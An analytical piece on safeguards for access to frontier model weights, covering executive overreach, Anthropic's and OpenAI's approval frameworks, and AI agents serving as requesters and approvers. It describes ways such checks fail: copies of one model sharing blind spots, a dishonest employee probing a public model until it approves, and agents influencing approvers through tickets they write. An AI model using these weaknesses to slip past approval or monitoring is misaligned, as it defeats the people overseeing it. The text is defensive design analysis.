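An approval rule for researchers may not restrain the people who run the company. A chief executive could order staff to change the access system, appoint a more compliant approver or ask for an exception. As with the US president's authority over nuclear weapons, adding approvers lower down would provide little protection if they all felt bound to obey the same person.

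Automation could make the problem worse. Today, an executive who wants to misuse a model probably needs help from engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. If AI agents did the engineers' work, the executive might not need anyone's help. Anthropic recommends that companies restrict and monitor everyone's use of their models, "up to and including the company's CEO", and it has good reason to link this recommendation to the automation of research.

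Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. For example, if it develops a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that the risks are contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development if necessary. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. Anthropic answers that a developer that stopped alone might fall behind less careful competitors. That is a reasonable argument against delaying a model, but a less convincing one against requiring a second signature for the chief executive's access, which would take little time.

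For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, jointly approve the company's reports on the risks of its models and decide whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The board must also approve changes to the policy, so the chief executive cannot rewrite it alone.

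Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The group is not a required approver, because the leaders can go ahead without its consent.

Anthropic applies a stricter test of independence to the outsiders who review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Few employees could pass this test, since they depend on the company for their pay. But a company could adapt it for requests from executives by choosing an approver whose job and pay the executive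 does not control, such as someone who answers to the board.

Anthropic also relies on its employees to speak up. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. If each of 200 people independently had a 2% chance of reporting a serious problem, the chance that at least one would report it would be 98%. The true figure could be far lower if their decisions aren't independent, for example because everyone fears the same executive or expects someone else to report the problem.

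### AI agents as requesters and approvers

AI agents may soon make more requests than people can check. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If 1,000 agents each made one request a day and a person spent two minutes checking each request, a day's requests would take 33 hours to check. Thiergart and colleagues avoid some of these requests by having AI-written experiments run in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the weights. Code that needs direct access to the weights must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature.

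Companies could also let AI agents act as approvers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. The company hopes that by January 2027 AI will search the records of all its critical development work for signs of misconduct by employees or other AI systems. An AI approver would have more power than that search, because it could let misconduct happen rather than only detect it afterwards.

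Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent may have no access to sensitive data yet be able to approve someone else's access. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this. Parisel therefore proposes mapping which agents can influence each other, either by communicating directly or because one can write something that the other reads. An example would be an agent that writes the support tickets an approving agent relies on.

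To decide which links matter, Parisel calculates a distance between the resources that two agents can act on:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the company's structure of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. For resources in different departments, D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. For resources in the same department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. The map includes a link only if the greatest distance reaches a threshold the company chooses.

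With a threshold of 0.4, the map would leave out a requesting agent and an approving agent that worked entirely within one department. But those two may well share instructions and information, which makes the approver less independent. A company that used this method to check approvals would need a low threshold. Parisel's framework is theoretical, and its illustrative example does not test working agents.

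Several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several approvers, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose one copy wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, and four-fifths of these errors come from blind spots that every copy shares. Two copies would then both approve about 8% of bad requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Adding eight more copies would barely lower this rate. If the model is also available to the public, a dishonest employee could test different justifications on it at home until it approved one.

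Models from different developers might share fewer blind spots, although they may have learned from much of the same text. A person and an AI agent probably share even fewer. If a person misses 30% of bad requests and an agent misses 10%, 3% would get past both if their errors were unrelated. To get close to that figure, the company should hide the agent's verdict until the person has decided, because otherwise the person may just agree with it.

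A company that uses several agents to approve requests could give each one a specific question, such as whether the amount of data requested fits the stated purpose, and record which agent gave each answer. But a dishonest employee may learn what satisfies every agent. A safer design would let any agent refuse a request and still require a person to approve any copying of the weights.
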